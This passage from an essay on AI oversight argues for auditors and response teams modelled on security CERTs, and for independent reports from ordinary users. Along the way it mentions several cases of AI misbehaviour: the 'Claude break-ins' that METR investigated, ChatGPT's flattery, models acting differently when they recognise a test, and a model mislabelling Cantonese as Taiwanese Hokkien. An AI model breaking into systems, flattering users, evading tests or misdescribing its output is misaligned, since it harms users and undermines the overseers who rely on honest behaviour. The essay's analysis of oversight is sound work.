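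The dated commitments also give the auditors no power to stop a model and no duty to publish their findings. Each company will choose its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client. Better terms might include those of METR's investigation of the Claude break-ins, for which Anthropic agreed to let METR read records from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. But the initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and extending it requires Anthropic's consent.

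### Security response teams are a closer model

Software security has long combined open reporting with secrecy. Anyone may report a flaw to a computer emergency response team, or CERT. The team checks the report, privately tells the software's maker, and warns other companies whose products may share the flaw. Later it publishes an advisory on how users can protect themselves. The first such team started at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-spreading program disrupted much of the early internet. It normally publishes 45 days after first contacting the maker, whether or not a fix is ready. It can't compel a company to fix a flaw, but the deadline gives the company a strong reason to.

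Under this arrangement, a stranger without credentials can still start the process, which is the most useful part of Cofacts. It drops immediate publication because publishing a working attack immediately would be reckless. The proposed coordination centre for flaw disclosure follows the same pattern. Tang asked for AI equivalents of these teams in the conversation with OpenAI.

The comparison fails where outsiders lack access to the model. A security researcher can usually install the software and reproduce the flaw on their own computer, and users can install the repair themselves. Nobody outside the company can do either with a model that runs only on its servers. An AI response team would therefore need the right to question the developer and see the relevant records, or it would be forwarding complaints it could not check.

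Tang's preferred model is cybersecurity rather than nuclear non-proliferation, which sets a threshold that almost nobody may cross. Kwon and Casper take a different lesson from the nuclear industry, where American inspectors work inside power plants with live access to monitoring data. The right model depends on how much damage the first failure could do. Response teams, as used in cybersecurity, learn from faults that have already appeared. That is acceptable when early cases are mild, as they were with ChatGPT's flattery, but if the first case could be a catastrophe, inspectors have to be in place beforehand.

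### What developers and their auditors would still miss

Outside volunteers are still needed. In the AI Now Institute interview, Tang also calls central oversight brittle because it has no backup when it fails. Anthropic's experience supports this. It found no sign in its pre-release audits of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins, and it missed a case when it first searched the records. A second developer or a government agency using the same tests might well have missed the same things.

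Reports from ordinary users also avoid the main weakness of testing, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. These reports can't establish how often a fault occurs, because nobody knows how many people encountered it without reporting it. But a few well-documented complaints can prove that a fault exists in real use, even if every test missed it.

Local knowledge matters most where testers don't know what a right answer looks like. In 2023 Tang told OpenAI that its models, when asked for Taiwanese Hokkien, replied in Cantonese and described the reply as Taiwanese. Any older person in southern Taiwan would notice at once, while an English-speaking test team might record the reply as fluent. This mistake may be fixed in newer models, but similar ones are likely wherever a language or custom is rare in the training data.

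Independence is the hardest of these advantages to replace. An auditor hired by the developer sees only what the developer agrees to show, much as raters on X can judge only the notes that someone submits. Hugging Face didn't need permission to examine the attack, because the evidence was on its own servers. As agents deal more often with banks, hospitals and government websites, these organizations will hold similar evidence and could contribute a great deal to distributed AI oversight.

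There is therefore a strong case for relying on many independent observers to notice faults in public products, judge whether an answer is fair, recognise harm to a particular community, tell other users about these problems, and put pressure on a developer that would prefer to wait. For watching internal use, establishing what an agent did and why, handling dangerous details, and stopping a system, the case for people with privileged access is strong.

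The tasks overlap when an outsider has half of the evidence, as the Philadelphia police did with the false tip. An auditor or response team with access to the developer's records could accept such reports from anyone, check them against those records, and tell the sender what it found. It would need a deadline for replying and permission to publish if the developer did nothing, neither of which the December pledges include.
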